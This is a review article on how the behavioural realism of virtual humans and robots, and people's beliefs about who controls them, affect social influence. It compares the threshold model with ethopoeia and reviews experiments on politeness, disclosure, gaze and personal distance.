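# Behavioural realism and the social influence of virtual humans and robots

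## What behavioural realism is and how influence is measured

Behavioural realism is the degree to which a virtual human (a human-like character on a screen or in virtual reality) behaves as a person would in the same situation. It is separate from appearance realism, which is how closely the character's static look resembles a real person's. A figure with photographic skin that stands frozen and stares past anyone who walks up to it has high appearance realism but almost no behavioural realism. Even a cartoon with dots for eyes can have high behavioural realism if it looks up when someone comes in and nods as they finish a sentence. For about twenty-five years, psychologists and computer scientists have been trying to work out which kind of realism has more effect on the person facing the character.

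*Social Interaction With Agents and Avatars in Immersive Virtual Environments* (Kyrlitsias and Michael-Grigoriou, 2022), a survey of the field, describes how characters like these already stand in for patients when doctors train and for audiences when people practise public speaking. Such uses depend on people treating the character at least somewhat as they would treat a person. A character treated that way may also be able to change people's minds or get them to do things. The general term for this is social influence, which occurs when the presence or actions of another person, real or apparent, change what someone does, feels or believes.

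Much of the research has measured social presence rather than influence. Social presence, which some authors call copresence, is the sense of being with another person. *A Systematic Review of Social Presence* (Oh, Bailenson and Welch, 2018) gathered 233 findings from 152 studies on what predicts it. More realistic behaviour usually raised it, most consistently when the behaviour suggested that the character was aware of the person, for example by meeting their eyes or nodding at the right time. More realistic looks sometimes raised it, sometimes made no difference and occasionally lowered it. The evidence on social presence therefore favours the cartoon, but it is harder to establish whether the cartoon also has more influence.

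### Who or what is in control

An agent is a virtual human or robot that a computer program controls. An avatar is a virtual human that a person controls in real time. Many people use "avatar" for both. In *Avatars and Computer-Mediated Communication*, Nowak and Fox (2018) found that communication researchers also define the word inconsistently.

In practice, most avatars are partly agents, as Kyrlitsias and Michael-Grigoriou point out, because a typical headset tracks the head and hands while software generates the legs and often the face. Software can also alter tracked expressions and movements. In one experiment they cite, it exaggerated each person's smile before the partner saw it, and the conversations went better.

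A character's appearance need not reveal who or what controls it. In *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish who actually controls the character, who the experimenter says controls it, and who the participant thinks controls it. Perceived agency is the degree to which people believe that a person, rather than a program, controls the character, and this belief can be wrong. (Researchers also use "agency" for the unrelated feeling of controlling one's own virtual body.) The two main theories in the field disagree about how much perceived agency matters. In the threshold model, influence depends on perceived agency and behavioural realism together, while in ethopoeia, social cues trigger social responses even when people know they are dealing with a machine.

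### Three meanings of "realistic"

Researchers who write "behavioural realism" may mean any of three things, and it is quite possible to have one without the others.

Some researchers use "behavioural realism" to mean fidelity, or how closely a character's movements match those of a human body. Fidelity is a property of the animation, so an engineer could measure it without any viewers.

Others mean responsiveness, or whether the behaviour depends on what the other party is doing. Behaviour is contingent when the other party's actions trigger and time it. A nod at the end of a speaker's sentence is contingent, but an identical nod on a timed loop is not, so behaviour can have perfect fidelity and no responsiveness. Behaviour can also be responsive without resembling anything a human body does. In a 2018 experiment that Kyrlitsias and Michael-Grigoriou describe, Roth and colleagues gave people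 abstract, box-shaped avatars and displayed eye contact as floating bubbles and joint attention as particles. These additions strengthened participants' sense of social presence and affected how they behaved.

The remaining meaning of behavioural realism is the observer's impression that a real person is behind the movement. Huang, Singh and Miller (2025) define it this way in *Experience Level Influences User's Criteria for Avatar Animation Realism* and argue that it differs from fidelity. They tested the idea in VRChat, a social platform where software estimates most users' leg movements. Thirty-seven people rated 64 short animations from 1 to 10, with a high score meaning that it felt like watching a real user. Some clips were professional motion capture. In others, the researchers acted out the same movements inside VRChat with a headset and hand controllers. People with little or no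 VRChat experience found the motion capture much more real, while those with moderate experience leaned towards the VRChat clips, presumably because real users' movements look slightly broken there. Several users said they judged clips by whether they or their friends had ever achieved the same effect in VRChat.

An experimenter can set fidelity and responsiveness directly, but the impression of a person arises in the observer and overlaps heavily with perceived agency. If a researcher defines behavioural realism as that impression, then the claim that realism makes people believe a person is there is circular. A safer definition is resemblance to what a person would do in the same situation. This definition covers responsiveness as well as fidelity, since people in conversation react to each other. It also allows for the possibility that a behaviour can be overdone. Oh and colleagues cite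 an experiment in which participants reacted badly to a partner who held mutual gaze for too long.

### How experiments isolate behaviour

The simplest way to measure a behaviour's influence is to compare the same character with and without it. Two randomly assigned groups meet a character with the same face, voice and script, but it nods for only one group. If the groups then differ by more than chance would produce, the nodding is responsible. The effect may still come from movement alone, because a nodding head moves more than a still one. A stricter comparison shows the second group the same nods at moments unconnected with what the person is saying. Both groups then see the same amount of movement, and they differ only in whether the nods respond to the person's speech.

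A second method keeps the character's behaviour the same but changes what participants believe about who controls it. Experimenters tell one group that a person controls the character and the other that a program does. Zhang and colleagues note that in many studies a program runs the character for both groups and only the introduction differs. This method works only if participants believe what they are told. Oh and colleagues suggest that some may doubt it when the character doesn't behave as they expect a person or a program to. Careful experimenters ask participants afterwards what they believed.

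Experimenters can also use a Wizard of Oz set-up, in which a hidden human operator controls the character's speech and movement while participants believe it is a program. The character is then as responsive as a person, regardless of what the software can do. However, the operator usually knows which condition is running and may unintentionally act differently as a result.

Zhang and colleagues combined several of these methods. Their 24 participants each interviewed four virtual characters, asking each the same five questions. For some answers the lead experimenter controlled the character live, through a headset that tracked her head, hands, eyes and face. For others she triggered clips she had recorded earlier in her own voice. In two of the four conditions, control switched between live and recorded after the second answer, without any announcement. The researchers found no sign that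 participants revised their belief about who was in control, which stayed close to what they had heard at the start. Ratings of likeability and co-presence, however, were generally higher when the live human control came later and lasted longer. So participants' beliefs and the character's behaviour had separable effects within a single conversation. However, 24 people are too few to show that belief never shifts, and because follow-up questions were banned, the study didn't test the recordings with unexpected questions.

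### Ratings, automatic reactions and deliberate change

Kyrlitsias and Michael-Grigoriou sort outcomes by whether they are measured through questionnaires, recorded behaviour or physiology. For questions about influence, it is more useful to sort them by what has changed.

Ratings record what people say about the character or the encounter, such as how likeable the character was or how present it felt. A standard questionnaire for social presence is the Networked Minds inventory. *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026), an experiment on contributions to a shared fund, used the inventory's eight co-presence items. Four ask about the participant's own experience and four about what they think their partner experienced. Many researchers write their own items. The measures varied so much that Oh and colleagues decided not to combine the results statistically, and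 "social presence" may not refer to quite the same quantity in two different papers.

Automatic reactions include where people look, how fast their hearts beat, how far they stand from a character (even one that never moves) and skin conductance, which rises when the sweat glands become active. People mostly do not choose these reactions, so they are less likely to come from politeness to the experimenter. However, they are harder to interpret, since skin conductance, for example, rises with both interest and alarm.

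Deliberate change covers attitudes, choices and compliance, such as coming to agree with a speech, accepting an offer, going along with a group's answer or disclosing something private. A questionnaire can also measure this if its questions are about the issue and not the character.

Results often differ between these classes of outcome. In a 2009 experiment by Groom and colleagues, which Kyrlitsias and Michael-Grigoriou summarise, participants rated a virtual human worse when it had lip-synchronised speech and body movement, but it persuaded them just as well. In *A meta-analysis of the impact of the inclusion and realism…* (2007), Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen pooled 25 studies and found larger effects on subjective responses than on behavioural ones. The behavioural measures were of outcomes such as memory and task performance, so this is only indirect evidence about persuasion or compliance.

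The largest recent synthesis found differences between responses to agents and humans in both ratings and behaviour. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, pooled 146 studies in which people dealt with either an agent or a human who performed equally well. People rated the agents as less likeable, less competent and less socially present, but some other ratings, such as satisfaction with the interaction, hardly differed. People relied on agents about as much as on humans, disclosed about as much to them and did about as well at the task. They were clearly less generous to agents, for instance when dividing money, and this difference was among the larger ones. Zhou and colleagues criticise an earlier meta-analysis for pooling perceptions, physiology and task performance into a single measure of "social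 influence". That criticism looks right, given how much the results varied between outcomes.

The same caution applies to social presence, which researchers sometimes treat as a stand-in for influence even though the two are different. Some of the evidence linking them is correlational. In one study, participants who reported more social presence were more willing to accept a virtual human's offer in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept the share or leave both with nothing. Those participants were not assigned to feel more presence, and agreeable people might both give higher ratings and accept more offers.

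Greater social presence can also have unwanted effects. Oh and colleagues cite a study in which speakers who found a virtual audience more socially present tended to give worse speeches. In another, a politician's greater social presence was associated with stronger agreement only among people who already liked him. A presence questionnaire would therefore have been a poor measure of whether he persuaded anyone else.

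### How to read the designs and effect sizes

Many of the experiments use a 2 × 2 design, which varies two factors with two settings each, giving four conditions. Guadagno, Swinth and Blascovich used this design in a 2011 study of a virtual counsellor, which Kyrlitsias and Michael-Grigoriou describe. The counsellor either smiled or did not, and participants heard that either a person or a program controlled it. A main effect is the effect of one factor averaged over the other, such as the effect of smiling across all participants. An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on the other. In this study, smiling improved evaluations among participants who thought they faced a program but worsened them among those who thought they faced a person. This is an interaction, and averaging over both groups would have hidden most of it.

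In numbers, an interaction is a difference between differences. The VRChat ratings that Huang and colleagues collected make a good worked case.

| Experience of VRChat | People | Rating of headset-recorded clips minus rating of motion capture |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 hours | 18 | −2.957 |
| 10 to 500 hours | 12 | +0.852 |
| Over 500 hours | 7 | −0.821 |

The interaction between the first two rows is 0.852 − (−2.957) = 3.809 points, which is very large on a ten-point scale. The third row breaks the trend, and with seven people its difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold). The researchers also could not assign people to spend 500 hours in VRChat, so the groups may differ in ways other than experience.

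Points on a ten-point scale do not compare with centimetres of distance or dollars shared. Researchers therefore divide the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within a group:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Some papers report the share of variance explained instead. Yee and colleagues found that adding a face to an interface explained about 2.5% of the variance in results, equivalent to a d of roughly 0.32 for two groups of equal size. If scores follow a bell curve, about 63% of the people who saw a face would score above the average of those who did not, compared with 50% if the face had no effect. Making an existing face behave more realistically had a smaller effect than adding one.

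Effects of this size are hard to estimate precisely. The studies that Zhou and colleagues pooled had about 164 participants on average. With that many people split into two equal groups, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.31 on either side of d, so the interval around a d of 0.32 only just excludes zero. For the same reason, "no significant difference" in a small study is weak evidence that two conditions are equivalent. Zhou and colleagues ran a Bayesian analysis, which can weigh the evidence for no difference as well as against it. They found strong evidence of no difference in the trust that people showed in their behaviour, but the evidence was ambiguous for the trust that people reported.

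In a 2 × 2 experiment with separate groups, an interaction is even harder to detect because its estimate includes the noise in all four group averages. Detecting one takes about four times as many participants as detecting a main effect of the same size. An experiment with forty or fifty people can therefore rarely determine whether realistic behaviour matters more when people think they are facing a program, since that is an interaction.

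## Two explanations of why people respond socially to machines

The two main theories in the field differ on whether realistic behaviour should matter more when people think they are facing a program. The threshold model predicts that it should, because realistic behaviour can make up for the absence of a person. Ethopoeia predicts that people's beliefs about who is in control should make little difference.

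### The threshold model

Blascovich, Loomis and colleagues set out the threshold model in 2002 in *Immersive Virtual Environment Technology as a Methodological Tool for Social Psychology*. They wanted psychologists to run experiments in virtual reality, but such experiments are useful only if participants respond to virtual humans roughly as they would to people. The model is an attempt to specify when they do.

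The threshold model begins with two factors, perceived agency and behavioural realism. (The 2002 paper confusingly calls perceived agency "social presence".) The two add together, so a character with less of one can make up for it with more of the other. The character has social influence once the total passes a threshold.

One of the paper's examples is a flirting beach ball, which has no face or hands and so can do very little that resembles human flirting. According to the model, the ball could still affect someone who knows that another person is controlling it, but the same movements would fall far short of having that effect if a program were controlling it.

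Two further factors determine how much realism a program needs to influence people socially. The first is self-relevance, or how much the encounter matters to the person's goals. Dealing with a bank teller matters little to most people, so a customer might treat a crude virtual teller much like a human one. A job interview matters a great deal, so a candidate who knows the interviewer is a program will respond to it as to a person only if its behaviour is almost perfectly realistic. The second factor is the level of response that researchers measure. A program can make someone flinch without much realism, but it needs far more to change a considered decision. Neither factor makes much difference when people know they are dealing with a person.

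Blascovich and colleagues present the model as a graph, with perceived agency along the bottom and realism up the side. The threshold is a line that slopes down from the program end to the person end. Higher stakes or a more deliberate response make the line steeper by raising the program end. An invented equation can show how this works, though neither the equation nor its numbers come from the researchers:

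required realism = 0.05 + k(1 − P)

Here P is perceived agency, from 0 (certainly a program) to 1 (certainly a person), and k is the steepness of the line. Realism also runs from 0 to 1.

| Illustrative case | k | Known program (P = 0) | Unsure (P = 0.5) | Known person (P = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank teller | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Job interview | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Suppose a character's behaviour scores 0.4 for realism. It would do as a bank teller, even for customers who know it is a program. It would fail as an interviewer unless the candidate leaned towards believing that a person was in control (a P of about 0.61 or higher). Rearranging the equation as realism + kP ≥ 0.05 + k shows that the two factors add together, and that k sets how much realism the belief can replace. Being sure that a person is in control makes up for 0.9 points of realism in the interview,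 but only 0.2 at the bank.

Although the factors add up, their effects in an experiment need not. Suppose researchers stage the job interview with one character that scores 0.1 for realism and another that scores 0.97. Candidates who believe a person is in control respond to both characters, while those who believe they face a program respond only to the more realistic one. Realism therefore affects only the second group, and small experiments usually miss this kind of interaction.

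### Later versions of the model

In another 2002 paper, Blascovich described an intermediate step called social verification. *It doesn't matter what you are!* (von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues, 2010) quotes his definition, which centres on people's experience of "semantically meaningful communication with virtual others". Perceived agency and realism both strengthen this experience, and influence begins once it is strong enough.

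*Digital Immersive Virtual Environments and Instructional Computing* (Blascovich and Beall, 2010) describes a later, four-factor version of the model. Self-relevance and response level remain, but the other two factors have new names and somewhat different contents.

Theory of mind replaces perceived agency. It covers everything people attribute to another's mental life, including whether the other has one. People can place another anywhere between sentient and non-sentient, and they do not always attribute sentience even to humans. For example, some customers treat waiters as though they were not sentient (Blascovich and Beall). Blascovich and Beall also define agents and avatars by what the observer believes, regardless of who is in control. By their definition, Harry Potter is an agent because readers know he is fictional, while the Winston Churchill of a biography is an avatar.

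Communicative realism replaces behavioural realism. It depends on three things, which Blascovich and Beall rank in order of importance:

- Movement comes first. It can be as simple as shapes gliding around in two dimensions, as in a well-known 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, or as fine as a shift of gaze.
- Anthropometric realism, meaning human body parts, comes second. It matters because some movements require them. A character cannot wave without an arm.
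- Photographic realism comes last, and serves only to show which particular person the character represents.

The 2010 version is also more explicit about automatic responses. If a character that people know to be a program suddenly throws a punch, Blascovich and Beall expect them to startle about as much as if a person had thrown it, however crude the character looks. They cite no experiment on this example, but they do cite their group's studies of how far people stand from virtual humans. The stakes still matter for deliberate responses, and their examples range from chatting about the weather to falling in love. They place learning towards the high-stakes end and conclude that a computer-controlled teacher generally needs much more realistic nonverbal behaviour than a human-controlled one to teach equally well.

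The threshold model and ethopoeia now both predict that automatic responses don't depend on whether people think a person is in control. The theories still conflict over deliberate responses, especially when something is at stake.

### Ethopoeia

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, professors of communication at Stanford, came to the problem through desktop computers and television. In *The Media Equation* (1996), they argue that people respond to media as they do to real people and places, automatically and usually without noticing. Their explanation is evolutionary. For nearly all of human history, anything that acted socially was a person, so people could safely respond to social behaviour without first checking what produced it. People can remind themselves that they are dealing with a machine, but this takes effort, and they tend to fail when they are tired or busy with something else.

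Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, describe the process as "mindless", a term they take from the psychologist Ellen Langer. A few social cues call up a familiar script for dealing with people, and the user follows it without considering whether it fits. This kind of response, called ethopoeia, differs from anthropomorphism, which Nass and Moon define as a sincere belief that the object has human characteristics. For example, someone can be polite to a computer while being sure that it has no feelings.

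Researchers often conflate the two explanations, which have different implications for how people will respond to machines in the future. If the response is an evolved reflex, growing up with talking machines should do little to weaken it, but if it is a script that people have learned from dealing with other people, it could change as they learn separate scripts for machines.

Reeves and Nass tested the theory by taking a published finding about how people treat each other, replacing one of the people with a computer and running the experiment again. Their best-known example concerns politeness. People usually judge someone's performance more kindly when that person asks them about it than when a third party does. Their answers also vary less, since nearly everyone tells the person that things went well.

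To see whether computers get the same treatment, Reeves and Nass invited 22 experienced computer users to a tutoring session, one at a time. The computer showed only text and buttons on a black-and-white screen. It presented twenty facts about Americans, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and asked how much the participant already knew about each one. Participants thought their answers would determine what came next, but everyone saw the same facts in the same order. The computer then tested them, showed them which answers were right and displayed a message saying that it had done a great job.

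Half the participants rated the session on that computer, while the other half crossed the room and answered identical questions on a second one. Those who stayed at the first computer gave more favourable ratings on 20 of the 22 adjectives in the questionnaire, including "competent" and "friendly", and their ratings varied less. Afterwards, every participant denied that they would ever change an answer to be polite to a computer.

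With about 11 people in each group, a difference has to reach roughly 0.9 standard deviations to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, so the first experiment can't give a reliable estimate of the effect's size. However, Reeves and Nass found the same pattern when they replaced the second computer with a paper questionnaire, and again when the computers spoke. Other researchers have extended the result to virtual humans. In a 2009 experiment that von der Pütten and colleagues summarise, people rated a virtual agent called Max more highly when Max asked for the rating than when they filled in a paper form. Ratings that a character collects about itself may therefore partly reflect politeness, which is a practical problem for anyone who studies such characters.

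The experiments show that ratings depended on what asked the questions, but it is less certain that politeness was the cause. Reeves and Nass inferred politeness because the answers were kinder and more uniform, as they are between people. Similar results can have different causes, though, and staying at the same machine may have kept people in the mood of the session.

One common objection is that people are being polite to the programmer. Reeves and Nass reply that no participant reported thinking about a programmer, and that those who used two computers assumed one person had programmed both, so they would have had the same reason to be polite on the second computer. Von der Pütten and colleagues add two other explanations. The first is that people respond socially to machines out of ignorance or immaturity, which is hard to defend when the participants are healthy adults who use computers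 every day. The second is that the responses are a novelty effect that wears off, which they did not test in 2010, partly because most systems were too unstable to put in someone's home for three weeks.

The same approach produced many other findings. *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia*, an early paper by Nass and colleagues, reports that computer-literate people treated different voices as distinct agents and considered a computer's praise of another computer more valid than its praise of itself. In later experiments that von der Pütten and colleagues review, people rated a computer with a female voice as more competent on love and relationships, and one with a male voice as more competent on technology. They also liked a computer better when it complimented them, even when they knew the compliments were random.

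### More cues, stronger responses

In its simplest form, ethopoeia requires only some social cues. Nass and Moon also suggested that computers with more human characteristics are more likely to elicit social behaviour, which Von der Pütten and colleagues call the revised ethopoeia concept. In this version, realistic behaviour increases influence because nods and glances are additional cues, but the increase should be the same whether people believe they are facing a person or a program.

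The politeness experiments give the revision little support. When Reeves and Nass gave the computers recorded human voices, participants were no more polite to them than to computers that used text. They concluded that it takes very little to make people respond socially. If so, a nod or a glance might add little to a character that already talks, at least for responses as undemanding as politeness.

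Some cues may count for more than others. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, divide them into primary and secondary. Primary cues are each enough to produce a social response: a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice, and a human or animal shape. Secondary cues, such as size, language, movement in general and a machine-sounding voice, are not enough alone. Blascovich and Beall put movement first. Lombard and Xu differ only partly, since they class gestures and gaze as primary and accept that other movement can have strong effects when it conveys a purpose. In one experiment they cite, a robot that gave way to people in a hallway evoked more social presence than one that did not.

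Their scheme explains the politeness experiment less easily. The original computer had no face, voice or humanlike shape, only language, which Lombard and Xu class as a secondary cue. They can still account for the result because they also hold that interactivity is enough to produce social responses. But the computer was hardly interactive. It appeared to adapt to each person but gave everyone the same information, so the appearance of interactivity must have produced the social responses.

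### What each theory predicts

The standard way to compare the theories is a 2 × 2 experiment that varies who participants believe controls the character and how realistically it behaves. The table shows how much social influence each theory predicts in the four conditions.

| Theory | Program, poor behaviour | Program, realistic behaviour | Person, poor behaviour | Person, realistic behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
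| Threshold model, deliberate response with high stakes | Little or none | Strong, if behaviour is near perfect | Strong | Strong |
| Threshold model, reflex such as startle | Same in all four | Same in all four | Same in all four | Same in all four |
| Plain ethopoeia | Same in all four | Same in all four | Same in all four | Same in all four |
| Revised ethopoeia | Weaker | Stronger | Weaker | Stronger |

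The row for plain ethopoeia is based on the assumption that even the poorly behaved character has enough cues to set off a response, which is probably true if the character speaks.

Von der Pütten and colleagues derived three competing hypotheses from these theories. If the threshold model is right, the program with poor behaviour should have less effect than the other three. If revised ethopoeia is right, realistic behaviour should increase the effect whatever people believe. If plain ethopoeia is right, all four should have the same effect. They describe the threshold model rather strictly, though, as requiring that an agent be indistinguishable from an avatar before people respond to it socially. Blascovich and Beall require near-perfect realism only when the encounter is highly self-relevant, so finding that people respond socially to a crude program in a low-stakes experiment is only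 weak evidence against the threshold model.

It is also not always obvious which direction of change counts as "social influence" in the table. People often disclose more about themselves when they feel anonymous, so von der Pütten and colleagues reason that, on the threshold model, people should disclose more to a program that behaves unrealistically and that they know is a program, because they would hardly feel that anyone was there. But in a 2000 experiment by Moon, people revealed more intimate information to a computer that had first presented information about itself. Researchers take this as a social response, since people return each other's confidences in the same way. More disclosure can therefore be evidence that people are treating the machine socially or that they are not, so researchers need to decide which before they see the results.

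### Problems with the threshold model

The most serious problem is that nobody has located the threshold independently of the results it is supposed to explain. Researchers can only infer that a program's realism was high enough if it influences people who know it is a program, and too low if it doesn't. Blascovich and Beall say that communicative realism can't be measured directly, only through components such as movement, and they give no formula for combining the components into a score.

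It is possible to work out how much freedom this allows. Suppose researchers record only whether the character had influence in each of the four conditions. There are 16 possible patterns of results. The model excludes ten, because neither more realism nor a stronger belief that a person is there should ever remove influence. A researcher who can put the threshold anywhere can fit the other six:

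- influence in all four conditions
- influence in none
- influence only when people believe a person is in control
- influence only when behaviour is realistic
- influence only when both are true
- influence when either is true

Only the last is the pattern that people usually have in mind when they talk about the threshold model.

Von der Pütten and colleagues anticipated one such defence. In their experiment, behaviour affected some outcomes while belief affected almost none, and a defender might reply that even the better behaviour was not realistic enough. They point out that both program conditions would then have fallen below the threshold and both person conditions above it, so belief should have had a strong effect. This answers that defence well, but a defender could also say that the responses were automatic or that little was at stake. Either would make the threshold line nearly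 flat, and if the poor behaviour fell below that line and the better behaviour above it, behaviour would matter and belief would not.

These defences would be legitimate if researchers committed to them in advance. They could measure realism in one group of participants, find where influence begins and then predict what a second group will do. They could also test predictions that do not depend on the threshold's exact location. For instance, the gap in influence between a known person and a known program should widen as the stakes rise, and should be wider for considered decisions than for reflexes. If studies repeatedly found that raising the stakes left the gap unchanged, that would be evidence against the model wherever its threshold lay.

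It is also unclear whether appearance is part of behavioural realism. Blascovich and Beall say that communicative realism does not necessarily refer to a character's appearance, yet two of its three components, body parts and photographic detail, are aspects of appearance. They have good reason to include body parts, since a character without eyes can't make eye contact. Photographic detail is harder to justify if it only identifies someone. An experimenter who gives a character better skin therefore might or might not have raised its realism in the model's sense. The simplest solution is to count a body part only for the behaviour it makes possible.

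Finally, the two main factors may not be independent. Blascovich and Beall suggest that humanlike movement leads people to attribute sentience, so improving a character's movement may also change theory of mind, even if participants are told that a program is in control.

### Problems with ethopoeia

Plain ethopoeia has the opposite weakness, because it predicts no difference. Von der Pütten and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it equivalent to the null hypothesis, which ordinary significance tests can reject but never confirm. A large enough experiment can at least show that any difference is small. But even if two groups had identical averages, it would take about 190 people in each to rule out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Von der Pütten and colleagues had 83 participants in total, so where their two belief groups had the same average, a difference of about 0.4 standard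 deviations remained possible.

The theory also has a threshold, since Nass and Moon say that a machine needs "enough cues" to set off mindless responses. Lombard and Xu object that nobody has said how many are enough. When a machine fails to produce a social response, a supporter of the theory can always say that it had too few cues, just as a supporter of the threshold model can always say that it had too little realism. The theories differ mainly on whether believing that a person is in control lowers the amount of cues or realism required.

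It is also unclear whether the responses are mindless. Reeves and Nass treat participants' denials as evidence that the responses are unconscious, but an admission would hardly have counted against a social response either, so self-reports are a weak test. Other evidence is a bigger problem for the claim that the responses are mindless. Lombard and Xu cite an experiment in which some people laughed when a robot greeted them, which suggests that they had noticed something odd about the greeting. In another, people showed different personalities to chatbots than to humans. Schechtman found that people in a scripted text conversation did much more to build a relationship when they believed that their partner was a person. This counts against plain ethopoeia and also against the revised version, because the script gave everyone the same cues.

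Lombard and Xu respond that people can come to treat a machine socially in two ways. When it has many strong cues, they do so mindlessly. When it has few, they may still do so by deliberately imagining it as a person, as drivers do when they name their cars. The distinction is sensible and can be tested. If it is right, distracting people should do little to weaken their response to a realistic virtual human but should weaken their attachment to a car they have named.

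Other parts of their theory are harder to test. They propose that every media technology has some potential to evoke social responses, and argue that even a hammer has a subtle social element. They also deny that the theory fails if people treat machines differently from humans, since people treat children, strangers and friends differently as well. This is true, but researchers can't derive a testable prediction from a theory that allows for any difference between machines and people. Reeves and Nass's 1996 claim was easier to disprove, because they expected the results for computers to match the results for people.

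### Perceived mind

Both theories may focus on the wrong belief. People might respond to how much of a mind the character seems to have, which is separate from who controls it. Blascovich and Beall's move from agency to theory of mind is a step in this direction, because it allows that a person can know software is running a character and still attribute something like feelings or intentions to it.

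If P in the invented equation stood for perceived mind, realistic behaviour would help a character both directly and by making it seem to have more of a mind, which would lower the realism score it needs. For example, an interviewer with k = 0.9 and a realism score of 0.6 would fail if candidates attributed no mind to it, because it would need 0.95. If its attentive behaviour led them to attribute some mind to it, say 0.4, it would need only 0.59 and would pass.

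In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Gray, Gray and Wegner surveyed thousands of people and found that they judge minds on two dimensions, the capacity to feel and the capacity to plan and act. Respondents thought machines had some ability to plan but almost none to feel. If these two judgments affect different responses, people might readily take a machine's advice but see little reason to be generous to it. This would fit Zhou and colleagues' finding that people relied on agents about as much as on humans but were less generous to agents.

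The proposal could also explain why telling people that a program is in control sometimes changes little, because they may believe this and still respond to an apparent mind. But it can be misused in the same way as the threshold, since anyone can claim afterwards that an influential character must have seemed to have a mind. To avoid this, experimenters would have to ask participants separately who they thought was in control and what they thought the character could feel or plan, then check which answer predicted their behaviour. Reflexes would still need a different explanation, because someone can duck a virtual punch without attributing a mind to whatever threw it.

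## Gaze and personal distance

Ducking a virtual punch is poor evidence that people are responding to a person, because they might duck a thrown ball just as quickly. The distance they keep from a virtual human is more promising evidence, because the space people leave around a stranger depends on social cues such as eye contact. People also adjust this distance largely without thinking, so both theories predict that it will hardly depend on who they think controls the virtual human.

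### Why researchers measure distance

A virtual reality system has to track its user's position to draw the scene, so experimenters get a continuous record of distance without measuring it separately. Participants seldom realise that the record matters. In *Intelligent Agents Who Wear Your Face*, Bailenson, Beall and colleagues (2001) sampled people's positions about eight times a second, and afterwards none of their 16 participants had guessed that the study was about how close they stood.

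Researchers can also draw on decades of work in proxemics, the study of how people space themselves. According to the entry *Proxemics* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people tend to feel discomfort or anger when a stranger stands unnecessarily close, inside their "personal space bubble".

Distance is one of the ways people control how intimate an encounter feels. In 1965 the psychologists Argyle and Dean proposed equilibrium theory, in which physical closeness, eye contact and smiling all add to intimacy. People try to keep the total at a level that suits the relationship, so when one source of intimacy increases, they reduce another. For example, strangers in a crowded elevator can't move apart, so they avoid facing each other or making eye contact. The theory also implies that someone who gets too much eye contact from a stranger will step back if there is room.

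### Walking round a virtual stranger

In *Equilibrium revisited*, Bailenson, Blascovich and colleagues (2001) tested this prediction in a virtual room containing a single figure. Participants, who thought they were taking a memory test, had to walk all the way round the figure to read and remember a name on the front of its shirt and a number on the back. Some figures turned their heads to maintain eye contact, while others did not.

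On average, people came no closer to the figure than about half a metre. They left more space in front of it than behind it, and went much closer to a pylon of similar size and shape. Women kept farther from figures that made eye contact than from those that did not, as equilibrium theory predicts, but men showed no such difference. The researchers also varied how realistic the figure looked, but they went on to emphasise the effect of its gaze on distance.

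Hecht, Welsch and colleagues (2019), in *The shape of personal space*, object that participants may have had to come closer than they liked in order to read the shirt. The lab's headsets at the time showed only 680 by 480 pixels, which would have made the text harder to read. This makes the half-metre distance hard to interpret, but it is less of a problem for the comparison between figures, because everyone had to do the same reading.

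The watchful figure was also not clearly the more realistic one. Its gaze responded to the participant's movements, but few people would stare continuously at a stranger circling them. Participants may have kept away because the figure was staring, as they would from a person who did the same.

In *Intelligent Agents Who Wear Your Face*, the same lab kept the behaviour constant and changed only the face. The researchers photographed each participant and wrapped the pictures round a three-dimensional head. Half then met an agent with their own face, and half met one with a stranger's. Both agents blinked every two to five seconds and turned their heads by up to 85 degrees either way to keep looking at the participant.

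People stopped an average of 51 centimetres from the agent with a stranger's face but only 23 centimetres from the one with their own. The computer measured to the centre of the agent's head, so people who met their own face were almost touching it. With eight people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from about 10 to 46 centimetres. Bailenson and colleagues had predicted the result, reasoning that people need less space around their own face because it is more familiar, but participants may simply have wanted a better look. Under either explanation, appearance can matter a good deal when it determines who the agent seems to be, even if sharper skin texture would have little effect.

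### When the figure approaches

Bailenson, Blascovich and colleagues (2003) ran two further experiments that, unlike the previous two, varied participants' beliefs about who controlled the virtual human. They told some participants that a person controlled it and others that a program did. Participants walked up to the virtual human in the first of these experiments, and it walked up to them in the second.

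The first experiment gave some support to the threshold model, which implies that gaze matters mainly when people think they are facing a program. Participants who thought they were facing a program kept a greater distance when it made eye contact. Plain ethopoeia is consistent with this result only if the figures that did not make eye contact had too few social cues to trigger a response.

The pattern did not appear in the second experiment. When the figure walked into their personal space, participants moved farthest away if they thought a program controlled it. Neither theory predicts that a supposed program will influence people more than a supposed person. Participants may have suspected that a program, unlike a person, would walk straight through them instead of stopping in time. In that case, their beliefs influenced them by changing what they expected the figure to do, rather than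 how far they treated it as a person. Experimenters could check this by asking participants whether they had expected the figure to stop.

Later work in social virtual reality, where several people share a space through avatars, fits equilibrium theory only loosely. Miller, DeVeaux and colleagues tracked groups through eight weekly half-hour sessions and found that mutual gaze and interpersonal distance both increased over time. People may have stepped back to compensate for the extra eye contact, but they also became better acquainted and more used to the equipment. They stood farther apart in larger virtual rooms as well, so comparisons of distance between studies have to account for room size. The researchers also found that some pairs and groups consistently kept more distance than others, which makes it risky to compare small groups of different people, as most of the early experiments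 did.

*Close Enough?*, a 2026 paper on anxiety about personal space, describes proxemics in social virtual reality as underexplored. It also cites evidence that people can freeze in fear when a virtual character comes too close. Researchers who measure only distance therefore cannot tell a participant who is too alarmed to move from one who is comfortable.

### A forward stranger at a party

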